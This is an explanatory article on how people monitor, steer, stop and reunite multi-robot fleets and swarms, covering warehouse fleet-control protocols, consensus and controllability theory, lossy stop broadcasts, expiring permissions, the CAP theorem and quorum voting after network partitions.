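# Overseeing and Reuniting AI Systems Spread Across Many Machines

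## How control of many machines differs from control of one

Some AI systems act through one machine, such as a robot arm or a single self-driving car. Others act through many machines at once, such as carts that carry shelves around a warehouse, drones that search a forest together, or a robotaxi company's cars. The people responsible for either kind need to see what the system is doing, give it instructions, stop it and fix its faults. Each of these jobs is harder with many machines, mostly because a message can reach some machines but not others, and because the machines affect one another in ways nobody programmed.

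A *unit* is one physical machine with its own sensors, computer and means of acting. A *fleet* is a set of units, such as robotaxis, that run the same software and depend on a shared operator or cloud service but mostly act individually. A *swarm* is a set of units that coordinate mainly by exchanging information with their neighbours, with no permanent central controller. *CommandSwarm* (2026), a project on commanding robot groups in ordinary language, uses "swarm robotics" in a similar sense, to mean coordination through local sensing, local communication and decentralised control.

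In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) complain that people now use "swarm" loosely, for almost any group of machines. They compare 75,000 rubber ducks floating down a river in Chicago, a light show in which drones form the picture of a bird, and a flock of starlings. Most people would call the starlings a swarm but not the ducks. Engineers tend to count the drones as a swarm because the coordination succeeds, while biologists and psychologists don't. Vega and Nowzari define a swarm by the process behind its behaviour, regardless of how the result looks. If each drone flies a path that a choreographer computed the day before, the coordination comes from the choreographer and not from the drones.

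### Many bodies, with or without a centre

The number of machines in a system does not determine where its decisions are made. Amazon, for example, says it has one million robots in more than 300 facilities, yet *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by its robotics engineers, describes warehouse floors on which a "centralized coordinator" issues the tasks.

*Decentralisation* is the degree to which units make their decisions on board, from local information, instead of receiving them from one place. In the most centralised systems, one AI program directs many bodies. It collects readings from every unit, computes all their movements and sends each unit its part. A fleet is less centralised, since each unit handles most of its own driving and turns to a shared service for tasks or help. A swarm is the least centralised. In *EgoSwarm* (2026), for example, every robot carries a computer that interprets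 its camera images, chooses its movements and exchanges messages with its neighbours, without a central server. The robots did learn from a single set of recordings of people working together, so a system that operates without a centre can still have had one in training.

A single system can also make some decisions centrally and leave others to individual machines. Many warehouse operators connect robots of several makes to one central server. A common language for this is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), which the German car industry's association wrote with its counterpart for machine builders. Under it, some robots plan their own paths, while the server (the "fleet control") assigns errands and grants or refuses entry to certain zones.

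*Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025) explains that a central decision maker can weigh each robot's preferences against the group's goal, which allows better performance, but it must be running, within reach of every robot and powerful enough to solve the problem for all of them. The usual case for decentralising, given in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), is that the group has no single point of failure, tolerates the loss of members because they are much alike, and can rearrange itself when conditions change. It is less certain how far real swarms have these strengths. *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025), a critical review from the Université libre de Bruxelles, found that researchers often assume them instead of testing them. It also found no report, as of June 2025, of any commercial or industrial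 deployment of a robot swarm, and it recommends mixed designs that keep some central parts. On that evidence, the large civilian systems that people had to oversee by then were fleets.

### Oversight of one robot, then of twenty

*Oversight* is the ability of responsible people to observe, direct, stop and correct a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act similarly requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system can monitor it and notice anomalies, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. This wording easily fits one machine, but a system of twenty machines has halted only when all of them have.

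Suppose a technician oversees one warehouse robot, a flat cart that slides under a shelf, lifts it and carries it to a workstation. She can read the robot's position, load and battery level on one screen, or look at the robot itself. She directs it with one order and stops it with the red button on its side. If it does something wrong, she reads its log, finds the faulty rule and changes it. The radio link can still fail, but then she has only one robot to go and find.

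Now put twenty of these robots on the floor, with a server that sends them errands over Wi-Fi.

No single place holds the state of all twenty robots at one instant. Under the VDA interface, a robot sends its state when something relevant changes, and otherwise at least every thirty seconds. The server's map of the floor therefore combines twenty messages of different ages, and a robot that has dropped off the network stays on the map at the spot it last reported. A swarm doesn't have even this combined map unless somebody builds one. A remote operator needs remote access to information about the group, but a control algorithm that runs on the robots themselves does not, as *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of its subject, pointed out.

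Orders travel over the same radio, and some arrive late or not at all. Suppose that each message independently has a 99% chance of arriving. The chance that all twenty robots receive a given broadcast is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one broadcast in five leaves at least one robot on the old plan. Sending each order three times reduces the chance that any robot misses it to about 1 in 50,000. But repetition doesn't help when the losses share a cause, as when a Wi-Fi access point fails and eight robots lose contact together. A break in communication that leaves two or more groups unable to reach each other is called a *partition*, and it is much harder to deal with than independent message losses.

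VDA is designed for unreliable radio connections. The server releases a robot's route in stretches, and the robot stops at the end of each stretch unless the server has released more. The server cannot take back a released stretch, so it has to plan as though the robot had already driven it. A robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives on to the last released point. Somebody therefore has to choose how much to release at a time. With fifty metres, the robots rarely brake because they lack permission to continue, but a robot that loses contact may travel another fifty metres before it stops.

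Adding robots can also increase the work of the person who directs them. Kolling and colleagues describe this effort with the notation computer scientists use for how an algorithm's resource needs grow with the size of its input. If twenty robots run separate errands and the operator must attend to each in turn, the effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, *O(n)*. If one action commands them all, such as drawing a region on a map for them to search, the effort stays constant, *O(1)*. If the operator must personally coordinate the robots with one another, as when several of them push one box, the effort grows faster than the number of robots.

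Swarms are attractive mainly because the operator's effort can stay constant as units are added, but this has conditions. Somebody must translate a goal such as "clear the north aisle" into low-level behaviour for units whose rules contain nothing like it. *CommandSwarm* addresses this problem. The operator must also be able to reach the units. Operators steer swarms by broadcasting, selecting subgroups, tuning parameters or controlling a few designated leaders, and *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) notes that most work on these methods assumes members that an operator can program or contact. After a partition, that assumption holds for only some of the group.

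A stop command is as vulnerable to radio failure as any other order, and VDA calls the cancellation of an order "unreliable" for this reason. If the server withdraws a robot's permission to enter a zone, it must treat the permission as valid until the robot confirms the withdrawal. The interface partly addresses this by letting permissions expire, so that a loss of contact has some of the effect of a stop command. A robot whose permission expires before it enters the zone stays outside, while one already inside carries out a response that the designers set beforehand. A request that gets no answer counts as refused.

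VDA states that its document is not a safety standard, so emergency braking has to come from elsewhere, such as each robot's own scanners and brakes. Twenty robots that stop where they are may also block the aisles, much as Waymo's robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco in December 2025. Bryant Walker Smith observed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped cars were blocking others.

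Correction differs the most between controlling one machine and controlling many. Suppose every robot follows the sensible rule of waiting when the next spot is occupied. If four robots meet at a crossing and each needs the spot that the next one occupies, all four will wait indefinitely. A technician who reads any one robot's program will find nothing wrong with it. The blockage is an *emergent behaviour*, a behaviour of the group that isn't written in any single robot's rules. To remove it, she has to change how the robots interact and then install the change on all twenty, since one robot with the old rule can disrupt the new arrangement.

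A central controller does not abolish emergent behaviour. The engineers behind *DeepFleet* list congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves among the things that arise on their centrally coordinated floors. They trained four models to forecast how the robots would move and tested them on seven days of records from seven floors, which they had kept out of the training data. One measure was the share of travel time that robots lose by getting in each other's way. Forecasting sixty seconds ahead, the best model misjudged that share by 3.4% and the worst by 187%. So emergent behaviour need not be unpredictable, at least over a minute in a tidy warehouse. But the best forecast drew on about five million robot-hours of observed traffic, and reading one robot's program would not have supplied it. (Amazon also claims that DeepFleet will coordinate the robots and improve their travel time by 10%. The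 tests described above measure forecasts, which is a more modest thing.)

### Contact is one of five things to restore

*Reintegration* means bringing separated units back into one system. It requires contact, an agreed membership, shared facts, common goals and a settled chain of command. The example of the twenty robots shows why restoring contact doesn't restore the other four, though people tend to assume it does.

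Suppose the access point at the north end of the warehouse fails for ten minutes and eight robots lose contact with the server. Each drives to the end of its released stretch and waits. During the outage, the server gives robot 14's errand to robot 3. Staff close an aisle and issue a new map. A mechanic takes robot 17 away for repair and leaves a spare in its place, and a technician switches robot 11 to manual to steer it out of a doorway. Then the access point comes back, and every robot at the north end shows as "ONLINE".

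That signal shows only whether a robot is in contact, and VDA warns against using it to check a robot's health. The server's membership list is still wrong, because it includes robot 17, which is on a workbench, and omits the spare. The spare has its own serial number, and the server can't plan a safe route for it without its data sheet, which gives its size and what it can carry.

The robots' information differs as well. If the server sends an order that refers to the new map, a robot without that map rejects the order and returns an error, which reveals the disagreement at once. There would be no such error if only one group had recorded a spill on the floor.

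Robot 14 still holds the errand that is now assigned to robot 3. When the server sends robot 14 a new order, the robot rejects it because the old one is still active. This rule normally protects a robot's work from stray messages, but after a separation it keeps an obsolete order in place until the server cancels that order and the robot confirms the cancellation.

Finally, Robot 11 is online and reports its position correctly, but it is in manual mode. The person at the controls has charge of it, and the server must not send it orders until the mode changes. VDA also defines a halfway mode, in which a person steers and the server may queue orders for later, but the only immediate command it may send is a cancellation. The server can therefore have a perfect connection to two robots and be in charge of only one.

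In this story a server can check and settle each point, but a swarm has no such server. If its robots kept working in two groups, each group could come to act as if it were the whole system, a condition called split brain. The robots would then have to settle their differences among themselves, often under a rule that a minimum number of them, a quorum, must agree.

### What each kind of evidence can show

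Some sources of knowledge about these systems are much stronger than others. A theorem holds for every system, old or new, that meets its assumptions, but it may not hold for others. One proof in the survey by Kolling and colleagues guarantees that robots will gather at a single point if they can sense or receive their neighbours' positions and the floor has no obstacles.

Simulations let researchers vary one cause at a time with thousands of robots, at little expense. But control software that works in simulation may do worse on real robots, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. *Towards applied swarm robotics* adds a "deployment gap", because software that works on one model of robot may fail on another. Experiments with physical robots address the first gap but only part of the second. They also simplify the task. Laboratory robots that practise fetching objects typically carry nothing,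 and they work packed together, whereas many of the intended uses would spread them thinly.

Experiments with operators measure what a person at a screen notices and how quickly they act on it, but the results are specific to the screen and task that the researchers chose. Incidents in working fleets show that a failure can happen in service, but they are little help in estimating how often to expect it. Outsiders without the company's records can often only guess at the cause, and Smith calls his own explanations of the San Francisco jams speculation. Military field reports cover jamming and attack, which are hard to reproduce at full strength in a laboratory, but they come from parties with reasons to exaggerate and to conceal. These reports are also relevant to a legal dispute over "meaningful human control", meaning how much human judgement must govern a weapon's use of force.

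A novelist can work through a case that nobody has built, such as one mind whose bodies lose contact with each other and disagree when they reconnect. This is sometimes the quickest way to find a question that an engineer forgot to ask, though fiction is not evidence of what any machine has done.

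## What theory says about steering, observing and stopping a group

Much of the theory of group control starts from one simple rule because it lets engineers calculate exactly what a group will do. Each robot moves towards the average position of its neighbours, which are the robots it exchanges messages with. Engineers call this the *consensus model* because the robots end up agreeing on a meeting point. The same rule can also bring them to agree on a heading, a speed or an estimate of the temperature.

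### How fast a group agrees

Put some robots in a corridor and let x₁, x₂ and so on be their positions in metres. Each robot adds up the gaps between itself and its neighbours and moves to close them:

dxᵢ/dt = −Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ), where the sum runs over the neighbours j of robot i.

A robot whose only neighbour is two metres ahead therefore drives forward at two metres per second and slows down as the gap closes. For the whole group, the rule becomes dx/dt = −Lx, where x is the list of positions and L, the *Laplacian matrix*, is a table of the links between robots. Each robot's row has its number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 in each neighbour's column and 0 elsewhere. For four robots in a line, the rows are (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 2, −1, 0), (0, −1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1).

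Any disagreement among the robots is a mixture of basic patterns, each shrinking at its own steady rate without changing shape. These rates are the eigenvalues of L. The smallest is always 0 and belongs to the pattern in which all the robots stand at the same spot. The second-smallest, λ₂, is the rate at which the longest-lasting disagreement shrinks, so *Optimization of convergence rate via algebraic connectivity* (2019) treats it as a lower bound on how fast the group converges.

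For four robots in a line, λ₂ is 0.586. The most persistent disagreement, between the two halves of the line, takes 7.9 seconds to shrink to 1% of its original size. If each robot exchanges messages with all the others, λ₂ is 4 and the same reduction takes 1.2 seconds.

A line slows down a lot as it grows. With 20 robots, λ₂ is about 0.025 and the wait is about three minutes. With 100 robots, the wait is over an hour. A fully connected group speeds up as it grows, since its λ₂ equals the number of robots, but 100 robots would need 4,950 links. *Scalability and Fragility in Bounded-Degree Consensus Networks* (2019) finds that λ₂ can shrink towards zero in large networks where each unit has only a few links. Under some more complicated rules, in which a unit controls how quickly its acceleration changes, such a network fails to agree beyond a certain size.

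Where the links are placed can matter more than how many there are. *Stochastic versus deterministic consensus dynamics on graphs* (2019) compares two networks of 20 units and finds a higher λ₂ in the one with fewer links, because the other consists of two clusters joined by a single link. The effect can be large. Two fully connected groups of ten joined by one link have 91 links in total and a λ₂ of 0.17, while a star, in which 19 robots each talk only to a hub, has 19 links and a λ₂ of 1.

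The tutorial *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) adds that a higher λ₂ suggests more resilience to failures. The star is a reason for caution, since losing its hub isolates every other robot. Except in a fully connected network, λ₂ never exceeds the smallest number of units whose loss would split the group. A λ₂ of 2.3 therefore guarantees that the group can lose any two units without splitting, but a λ₂ of 1 doesn't guarantee that it can lose even one.

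All these figures assume that the links stay up. Real links come and go, but *Exponential convergence of multiagent systems with lack of connection* (Ancona, Bentaibi and Rossi, 2025) proved that a group can still agree exponentially fast. Roughly, the links have to work often enough in every stretch of time for at least one unit to influence all the others. Agreement is slow if that influence has to pass through many links.

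### Steering through one robot

A person can take over one robot, the *leader*, while the rest keep following the rule. *Interacting with networks* (Egerstedt, Martini and colleagues, 2012) describes this as selecting key individuals and dragging them around to move the swarm.

Suppose she drives robot 4, at one end of the line of four. She can place the other three wherever she likes, even though only robot 3 reacts to her directly, by planning backwards from robot 1, at the far end. Robot 1's speed equals its gap to robot 2, so if she wants robot 1 to move in a certain way, robot 2 has to be at x₂ = x₁ + dx₁/dt. That determines where robot 3 has to be, x₃ = dx₂/dt + 2x₂ − x₁, and then where she has to drive her own robot, x₄ = dx₃/dt + 2x₃ − x₂. By choosing robot 1's position, speed and acceleration at some moment, she chooses where all three followers are at that moment.

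A group is *controllable* if a leader can bring it to any arrangement. Rahmani, Ji and colleagues (2009) note in *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective* that a line with its leader at one end is controllable.

The same person can do much less with the fully connected group. Each follower's speed is the sum of all four positions minus four times its own position. Subtracting one follower's equation from another's cancels the sum, including the leader's position. The difference d between the two followers therefore obeys dd/dt = −4d, so it halves about every sixth of a second no matter how she drives the leader. Because the followers are interchangeable, she cannot move one without moving the others in the same way. As Egerstedt and colleagues point out, she controls only the average position of the group. To place every robot, she would need to drive all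 but one.

| Four robots | Links | λ₂ | Seconds until disagreement falls to 1% | Leaders needed to reach any arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 | 0.586 | 7.9 | 1 |
| Star | 3 | 1 | 4.6 | 2 |
| Ring | 4 | 2 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Fully connected | 6 | 4 | 1.2 | 3 |

So fast agreement and fine steering can conflict. Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-off Between Controllability and Robustness in Diffusively Coupled Networks*, found a similar conflict in larger networks. They measured robustness with the Kirchhoff index, which is the number of units multiplied by the sum of 1/λ over all the eigenvalues except zero. A low index means that random noise scatters the units less and that the network copes better with lost links. The index is 10 for the line of four and 3 for the fully connected group. Among networks with a given number of units and a given longest distance between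 any two, the most robust ones needed many leaders, and the ones that needed few leaders were less robust. (Abbas and colleagues set a strict standard for control, which has to work however strongly the units react to one another.)

The conflict matters only if the operator needs fine steering. If she only needs the group to follow her, she can drive her robot to a new place and park. The followers in the fully connected group cover 99% of the distance in 4.6 seconds, while the last robot in the line takes about 24. Even in the line, the arrangement she built lasts only a moment, because all the followers drift towards her robot once she stops. To hold a shape, engineers normally program the spacing into the robots and let x measure each robot's distance from its assigned place.

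It also matters which robot the operator drives. *On the reachability and observability of path and cycle graphs* (Parlangeli and Notarstefano, 2011) shows exactly which positions in a line give full control. Every position works if and only if the number of robots is a power of two. In a line of five, the middle robot fails because the two halves are mirror images and respond identically. In a line of six, the second robot fails too, although the line is not symmetric around it. In a line of twenty, the third, eighth, thirteenth and eighteenth robots fail. An operator who drove one of these could not move the line into some arrangements, and would not find the cause by examining the robot itself.

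Symmetry around the leader always rules out full control, but a network without that symmetry may still not be fully controllable. Researchers disagree about how common control is in irregular networks. Parlangeli and Notarstefano cite early simulations that found full control "unlikely". But *Graph Controllability Classes for the Laplacian* later reported numerical results suggesting that, among networks without symmetry, the share controllable from practically any choice of units rises with network size.

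Control that exists in theory may be useless in practice. Rahmani and colleagues proved that a controllable group can reach agreement as fast as the operator likes, but only if nothing limits how the leader moves, and real robots have top speeds. In the line, every extra robot adds another derivative to the plan, so a modest change at the far end can require extreme movements at the near end. *Controllability and Fraction of Leaders in Infinite Network* (2014) found that, in a chain where influence runs one way, control from the first unit alone shrinks to zero as the chain grows. Adding leaders restores control only if they are spread out along the chain and their share of the group does not shrink toward zero as it grows.

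### Seeing the group through one robot

An overseer often receives data from only a few units and has to infer the rest. A group is *observable* from those units if the overseer can use their movements over time to work out where every other unit is. Parlangeli and Notarstefano show that, under the consensus rule with two-way links, a group is observable from a set of units exactly when it is controllable from the same set.

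In the line of four, an overseer who watches robot 1 can reuse the operator's equations to work out robot 2's position from robot 1's position and speed, and then robot 3's position from robot 1's acceleration. In the fully connected group, an overseer who watches one robot can work out only the average position of the others. If the watched robot is at 0 and the other three are at 2, 4 and 6 metres, it moves exactly as it would if all three were at 4, so the overseer can't tell whether the others are spread out or all in one spot.

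Measurement error also limits this. Suppose each reading of robot 1's position is off by about a centimetre and readings come a tenth of a second apart. A naive calculation from successive readings then locates robot 2 to within about 14 centimetres, but robot 3 only to within about two and a half metres. Estimators that smooth over many readings do better, but their error still grows with distance along the line.

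The inference also assumes that every unit follows the rule. A faulty unit would corrupt the estimate, and so would a *Byzantine robot*, which sends false information through fault or malice. Intruders could also exploit the equivalence between seeing and steering. Someone who captures the end robot of a line could, in principle, both locate the whole group and move it. Parlangeli and Notarstefano mention this kind of security concern in passing.

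### Predicting a group from the rules of its members

Groups that follow the consensus rule are unusually easy to predict, because each robot responds in proportion to how much it differs from its neighbours, and a single matrix describes the group's behaviour in every situation. Most useful robots are harder to predict because their rules have thresholds and the neighbours they react to change as they move.

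Vega and Nowzari describe a robot that drives forward at constant speed and has a sensor that detects only whether another robot is in front of it. The robot turns one way as hard as it can when the sensor detects another robot, and the other way when it doesn't. The rule contains nothing about circles, but under the right conditions a group of these robots forms a ring and keeps circling. In one of their simulations, which started from random positions, circling began only after about 100 seconds, so a one-minute test would have missed it.

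The motion between two sensor changes is easy to calculate, but six such robots have 64 possible combinations of left and right turns, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Which combination comes next depends on where every robot is, so in practice people simulate the group and watch. Small changes to a rule can also have large effects. Kolling and colleagues describe a model of animal groups in which each animal avoids, lines up with or approaches others, depending on which of three zones the others are in. Changing the zone sizes or starting positions produces four different group behaviours, including a rotating ring and a parallel march. A software update that adjusts one distance could therefore change what the whole group does.

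People also disagree about which of these behaviours to call emergent. Vega and Nowzari imagine an observer who sees six objects moving evenly around a circle. The objects could be parts of one rotating wheel, separate things carried by a current without interacting, robots with the simple sensor, or robots programmed to form a circle around a target. Vega and Nowzari argue that whether to call the motion emergent depends on how finely the observer can see, how much of the surroundings is in view and what the observer knows about the inner workings. Some researchers they cite accept the first two conditions but not the third, and others hold that a behaviour is emergent or not regardless of what anybody knows.

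This dispute matters less for oversight than it may seem, because the system's response to a disturbance doesn't depend on the observer, even if the label does. If someone removes one of the six objects, the wheel and the drifting objects continue with a gap. Robots programmed to keep an even spacing close the gap, while robots with the simple sensor might form a smaller ring or lose the ring altogether. An overseer needs to know which of these will happen, and she can learn that only from the robots' rules or an experiment, not from a recording of undisturbed circling.

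*Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make emergent behaviour predictable by modelling the swarm as a density, much as a weather model treats air, instead of modelling each robot. The density changes as robots travel towards something, spread out from crowded places, and switch from one phase of the job to another, such as from searching to carrying. A neural network uses each robot's local observations to set how strongly each of these three processes acts, within fixed limits. Other equations turn the result into movements for that robot.

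Jin and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on e-pucks, which are small wheeled laboratory robots. The tasks were foraging, squeezing a formation through a narrow corridor, and a search in which some robots had to form a communication chain. When they disabled robots during the search, λ₂ fell but stayed above zero, so the remaining network never split. The method also outperformed hand-written controllers and versions of itself with fixed settings.

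This is evidence that designers can regulate a sequence of group behaviours with a few meaningful quantities, at least in tasks they have prepared for. Jin and colleagues call the missions proofs of concept, and the density equations match the robots exactly only in the limit of a very large swarm. An overseer could use a density forecast to see that a corridor is about to fill up, but not to identify the robot that will block it.

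### Stop orders and lost messages

A stop order is less likely to reach every unit as the group grows, even though stopping seems simpler than steering because every unit gets the same order. In the warehouse, a 99% chance of arrival at each unit left nearly one broadcast in five incomplete. At the same rate, if losses are independent, a stop order to 100 units reaches all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. On average one unit misses the order, and about a quarter of the time two or more do.

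One unit that fails to stop can set the others moving again if the group agrees on its speed by the consensus rule. Suppose 99 robots set their speed to zero but keep averaging with their neighbours, while a fault holds the hundredth at full speed. The faulty robot becomes an accidental leader. In a connected group, a leader with a constant value eventually draws all the others to that value, so the whole group returns to full speed. A stop order therefore has to switch off the averaging as well as the motors.

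As with the twenty warehouse robots, repetition makes up for independent losses. Even with 10,000 units, three broadcasts reach everyone 99% of the time.

But a 99% success rate per unit doesn't show that the losses are independent. The whole channel might instead fail for everyone 1% of the time, in outages that outlast the repeats:

| Broadcasts | Chance that all 100 units receive the order, independent losses | The same, shared outages |
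|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99% |

Measuring one radio at a time would give the same figure in both cases, even though repetition helps in only one of them. Jamming, in which an attacker floods the radio channel with noise, is worse than the shared outages in the table because the attacker chooses the moment. The chance of failure during an attack may be close to 100% even if it is 1% on ordinary days. A message could still get through by a route that the noise doesn't block, such as another frequency band or a light signal, or by a broadcast that continues until the jamming ends.

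The units can also relay the order to one another, which works better when they are tightly connected. If an order travels along a line of 100 robots with a 99% chance of success at each step, it reaches all of them about 37% of the time, the same as if it were sent to each robot directly with a 99% chance of success. But the first failure in the line cuts off every robot beyond it, so an average of about 37 robots miss the order, compared with one when it is sent directly. A network with several separate routes to each robot avoids most of these losses.

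The operator also needs to know that the units have stopped. If each unit replies once, and replies get lost as often as orders, she receives all 100 confirmations only about 13% of the time. When a unit doesn't reply, it is about equally likely that it never received the order or that it stopped and its reply was lost.

### Permission that expires

The warehouse interface's expiring permissions cover only entry to zones, but an operator can make permission for everything a unit does expire in the same way, so that the unit stops when messages stop arriving. Railways have long used a similar safeguard, the dead man's handle, which brakes a train when the driver lets go.

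This design provides a time limit for stopping rather than a probability of stopping. If permission lasts five seconds, every unit with a working clock and brakes will begin to stop within five seconds of the last extension, however many messages the jammer blocks, because the units don't need to receive a message to stop.

Units that stop when their permission expires will sometimes stop unnecessarily because messages get lost. If the operator sends an extension every second to 100 units, and 1% of the messages are lost independently, then stopping a unit after a single missed message causes about one unwanted stop every second. Requiring three misses in a row reduces this to about one every three hours, and requiring five reduces it to about one every three years. But a car at 15 metres per second travels another 75 metres in five seconds, so a longer permission also lets a unit run further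 when it does need to stop.

As before, this arithmetic fails when losses share a cause. A tunnel, or a crash of the server that sends the extensions, can stop a hundred vehicles at once, which is called a *common-mode failure*. Stopping can also be dangerous, because a car may halt on a railway crossing and a drone can't switch off its motors in flight. When its permission ends, a unit should therefore perform a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, which is whatever it can do by itself to reach a reasonably safe state, such as pulling over or landing. Even this can go badly when a whole fleet does it, as has happened when stopped vehicles blocked streets.

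An attacker who jams communications can keep a group running if it stops only when it receives a message, or halt a group that stops when messages cease. An attacker who forges messages can halt the first kind of group with a false stop order, or keep the second kind running with false messages extending its permission to run. Units in both kinds of group need a way to check who sent a message.

Relays can also let a group that has lost contact with its operator keep itself running indefinitely. This could happen if robots extend one another's permission whenever they hear from a neighbour that still has it. To prevent this, each extension should carry an expiry time that the operator sets and that the robots can pass on but not change.

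The designers also have to decide who sends the extensions. A person who has to press a button every few seconds for a hundred units will soon tire of it or press without looking. If a program sends the extensions automatically, they can keep arriving when nobody is watching. And if a unit's own software checks whether its permission has expired, a fault might let the unit keep going after it has. A separate timer that cuts power to the motors solves this problem for a warehouse cart, but not for a drone in the air.

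The two designs work well together because a stop order acts quickly and an expiring permission stops the units that the order doesn't reach. How long the permission should last depends on whether it is worse to stop a unit needlessly or to let it run too long. A cart that is safest standing still can have a permission that lasts a second or two. A drone over a crowd might hold its position after a short silence and fly to a landing site only after a longer one.

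## What theory says about separation and rejoining

Expiring permission deals with a unit that loses its operator. A harder case arises when a group splits in two and the units on each side can still communicate with each other and have work to do. Each side can record facts, hand out tasks and change plans without the other knowing. Most of the theory for this case comes from database engineers, who also have to keep copies of one record on many computers.

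### A consistent record or an answer every time

In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed that consistency, availability and tolerance of partitions trade off against one another. Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved a precise version in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Engineers call it the *CAP theorem*, after the three initials.

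The theorem concerns a value that any unit can read or change, such as whether aisle 4 is open. The value is *consistent* if the units behave as though they shared a single copy, so that every reading reflects the latest completed change. It is *available* if every request to a working unit eventually gets an answer. In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) recalls that the proof required availability even when messages get lost. According to *Circumventing the CAP Theorem with Open Æthernet* (2026), a partition in the proof blocks every message between the groups and can last indefinitely. The theorem is that, in a network without clocks, no system can guarantee both consistency and availability if such partitions can happen.

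To prove this, suppose the link between the northern and southern robots in a warehouse breaks while every robot's record shows aisle 4 as open. A northern robot then records the aisle as closed. Availability requires this change to go through, although no message about it can reach the southern robots. Later, somebody asks a southern robot about aisle 4. It has received exactly the messages it would have received if the aisle had stayed open, so it answers "open", and consistency fails. The robots can avoid this only if the northern one does not complete the change or the southern one does not answer. *Minimalistic System Modelling* (2024) gives the same argument for two copies of a database.

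*Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) points out that nobody can choose whether partitions happen, although people often summarise the theorem as "choose two of the three". Designers can choose only what to give up when a partition happens. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) notes that engineers already knew about this trade-off in the 1970s.

Clocks are of limited help to the robots. Gilbert and Lynch also proved a weaker result for units whose clocks run at the same rate but show different times. A clock lets a robot notice that a reply is overdue, but the robot still can't tell a broken link from a slow one, so in practice it declares a partition once the delay exceeds some limit. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* therefore treats a partition as the extreme case of delay. If messages take two seconds and a robot must answer within half a second, its answer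 can be roughly a second and a half out of date, even though no link has broken.

In *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, Gilbert and Lynch (2012) describe the theorem as one example of a conflict between safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens. A group that refuses to act on an old record keeps safety by giving up liveness.

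### Ten robots and a quorum of six

Suppose ten robots share one plan and change it only when a quorum of six votes for the change. Any two groups of six have at least two robots in common, since 6 + 6 − 10 = 2, so two conflicting changes can't both pass if each robot votes only once on a question. Six is the smallest quorum that guarantees this. With a quorum of five, two halves of the group could each pass and carry out a different plan, a failure called split brain.

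Now the group splits into six and four. The four must leave the shared plan as it is. The six may change it, but only if all of them agree. If one of the six runs out of battery, the remaining five must also leave the plan unchanged.

If the group splits five and five, neither half may decide. If each robot is equally likely to end up on either side, this happens in about a quarter of two-way splits. A split into four, three and three also leaves no part able to decide.

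Designers can avoid the five-five deadlock by giving robot 1 two votes. With eleven votes, the quorum is still six, so any split into two groups leaves exactly one with a quorum. The operator could hold the eleventh vote instead. She could then choose which half carries on, provided she can reach it and votes only once.

The robots have to count votes against the full list of ten. If they needed only a majority of the robots still in contact, some group could always continue, but after the six-four split both groups could change the plan, the six with four votes and the four with three. The four robots cannot tell whether the other six are wrecked or have just driven behind a hill.

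*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* notes a loophole in the theorem's definitions. Availability covers only working units, so a system could crash every unit in a minority and declare them "failed" while the majority keeps a consistent record. The paper objects that this defeats the purpose, since the theorem is about minorities that keep operating independently. The loophole is even worse for robots, because crashing four database servers poses little physical danger, but four drones recorded as failed may still be in the air.

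### What it costs to hold

Some robots have to keep flying while they hold a decision. A warehouse cart can wait at the end of its route for as long as its battery can power its radio, but a drone uses nearly as much energy to hover as to travel. If each of the four cut-off drones has 20 minutes of flight left and needs 8 to get home, they can wait 12 minutes for the other six. The partition in the theorem can last indefinitely, so they also need to be told what to do if contact hasn't returned by then. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover and has to circle, so somebody must keep a block of airspace clear for it.

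In traffic the time limit is much shorter. Two self-driving cars might approach a single-lane stretch of road from opposite ends, with a shared record that determines which goes first. Each drives at 15 metres per second and needs about 38 metres to brake gently. A car that loses contact 100 metres before the narrow stretch has about four seconds to get an answer before it must start braking. If both cars stop, they won't collide, but they may block everyone behind them.

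A unit's minimal-risk manoeuvre therefore has to stay safe whatever the other group decides. Each drone might have its own landing place and its own height for the flight home, and the six would not be allowed to reassign either, even with a valid vote. This keeps space reserved that is mostly empty, for the same reason that a VDA server has to keep a released stretch of route reserved when it can no longer reach the robot on it.

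### Putting two records back together

When contact returns, the two groups hold different histories. To combine them, the robots first need an order of events that all of them accept. Their clocks may have drifted, so many systems use a counter called a *Lamport clock*. Each robot adds one to its counter at every event and attaches the number to its messages. If it receives a number higher than its own, it continues counting from there. An event therefore always has a lower number than any event it influenced. But a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened earlier, because a robot with few events counts slowly.

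*Buzz* (Pinciroli, Lee-Brown and Beltrame, 2015) describes a programming language for robot swarms with a built-in shared table based on this principle. Each entry holds a value, a Lamport number and the identity of the robot that wrote it. When two robots hold different versions of an entry, the one with the higher Lamport number wins. If the numbers are equal, a rule written by the programmer decides, or, if there is no such rule, the version from the robot with the highest identity number wins.

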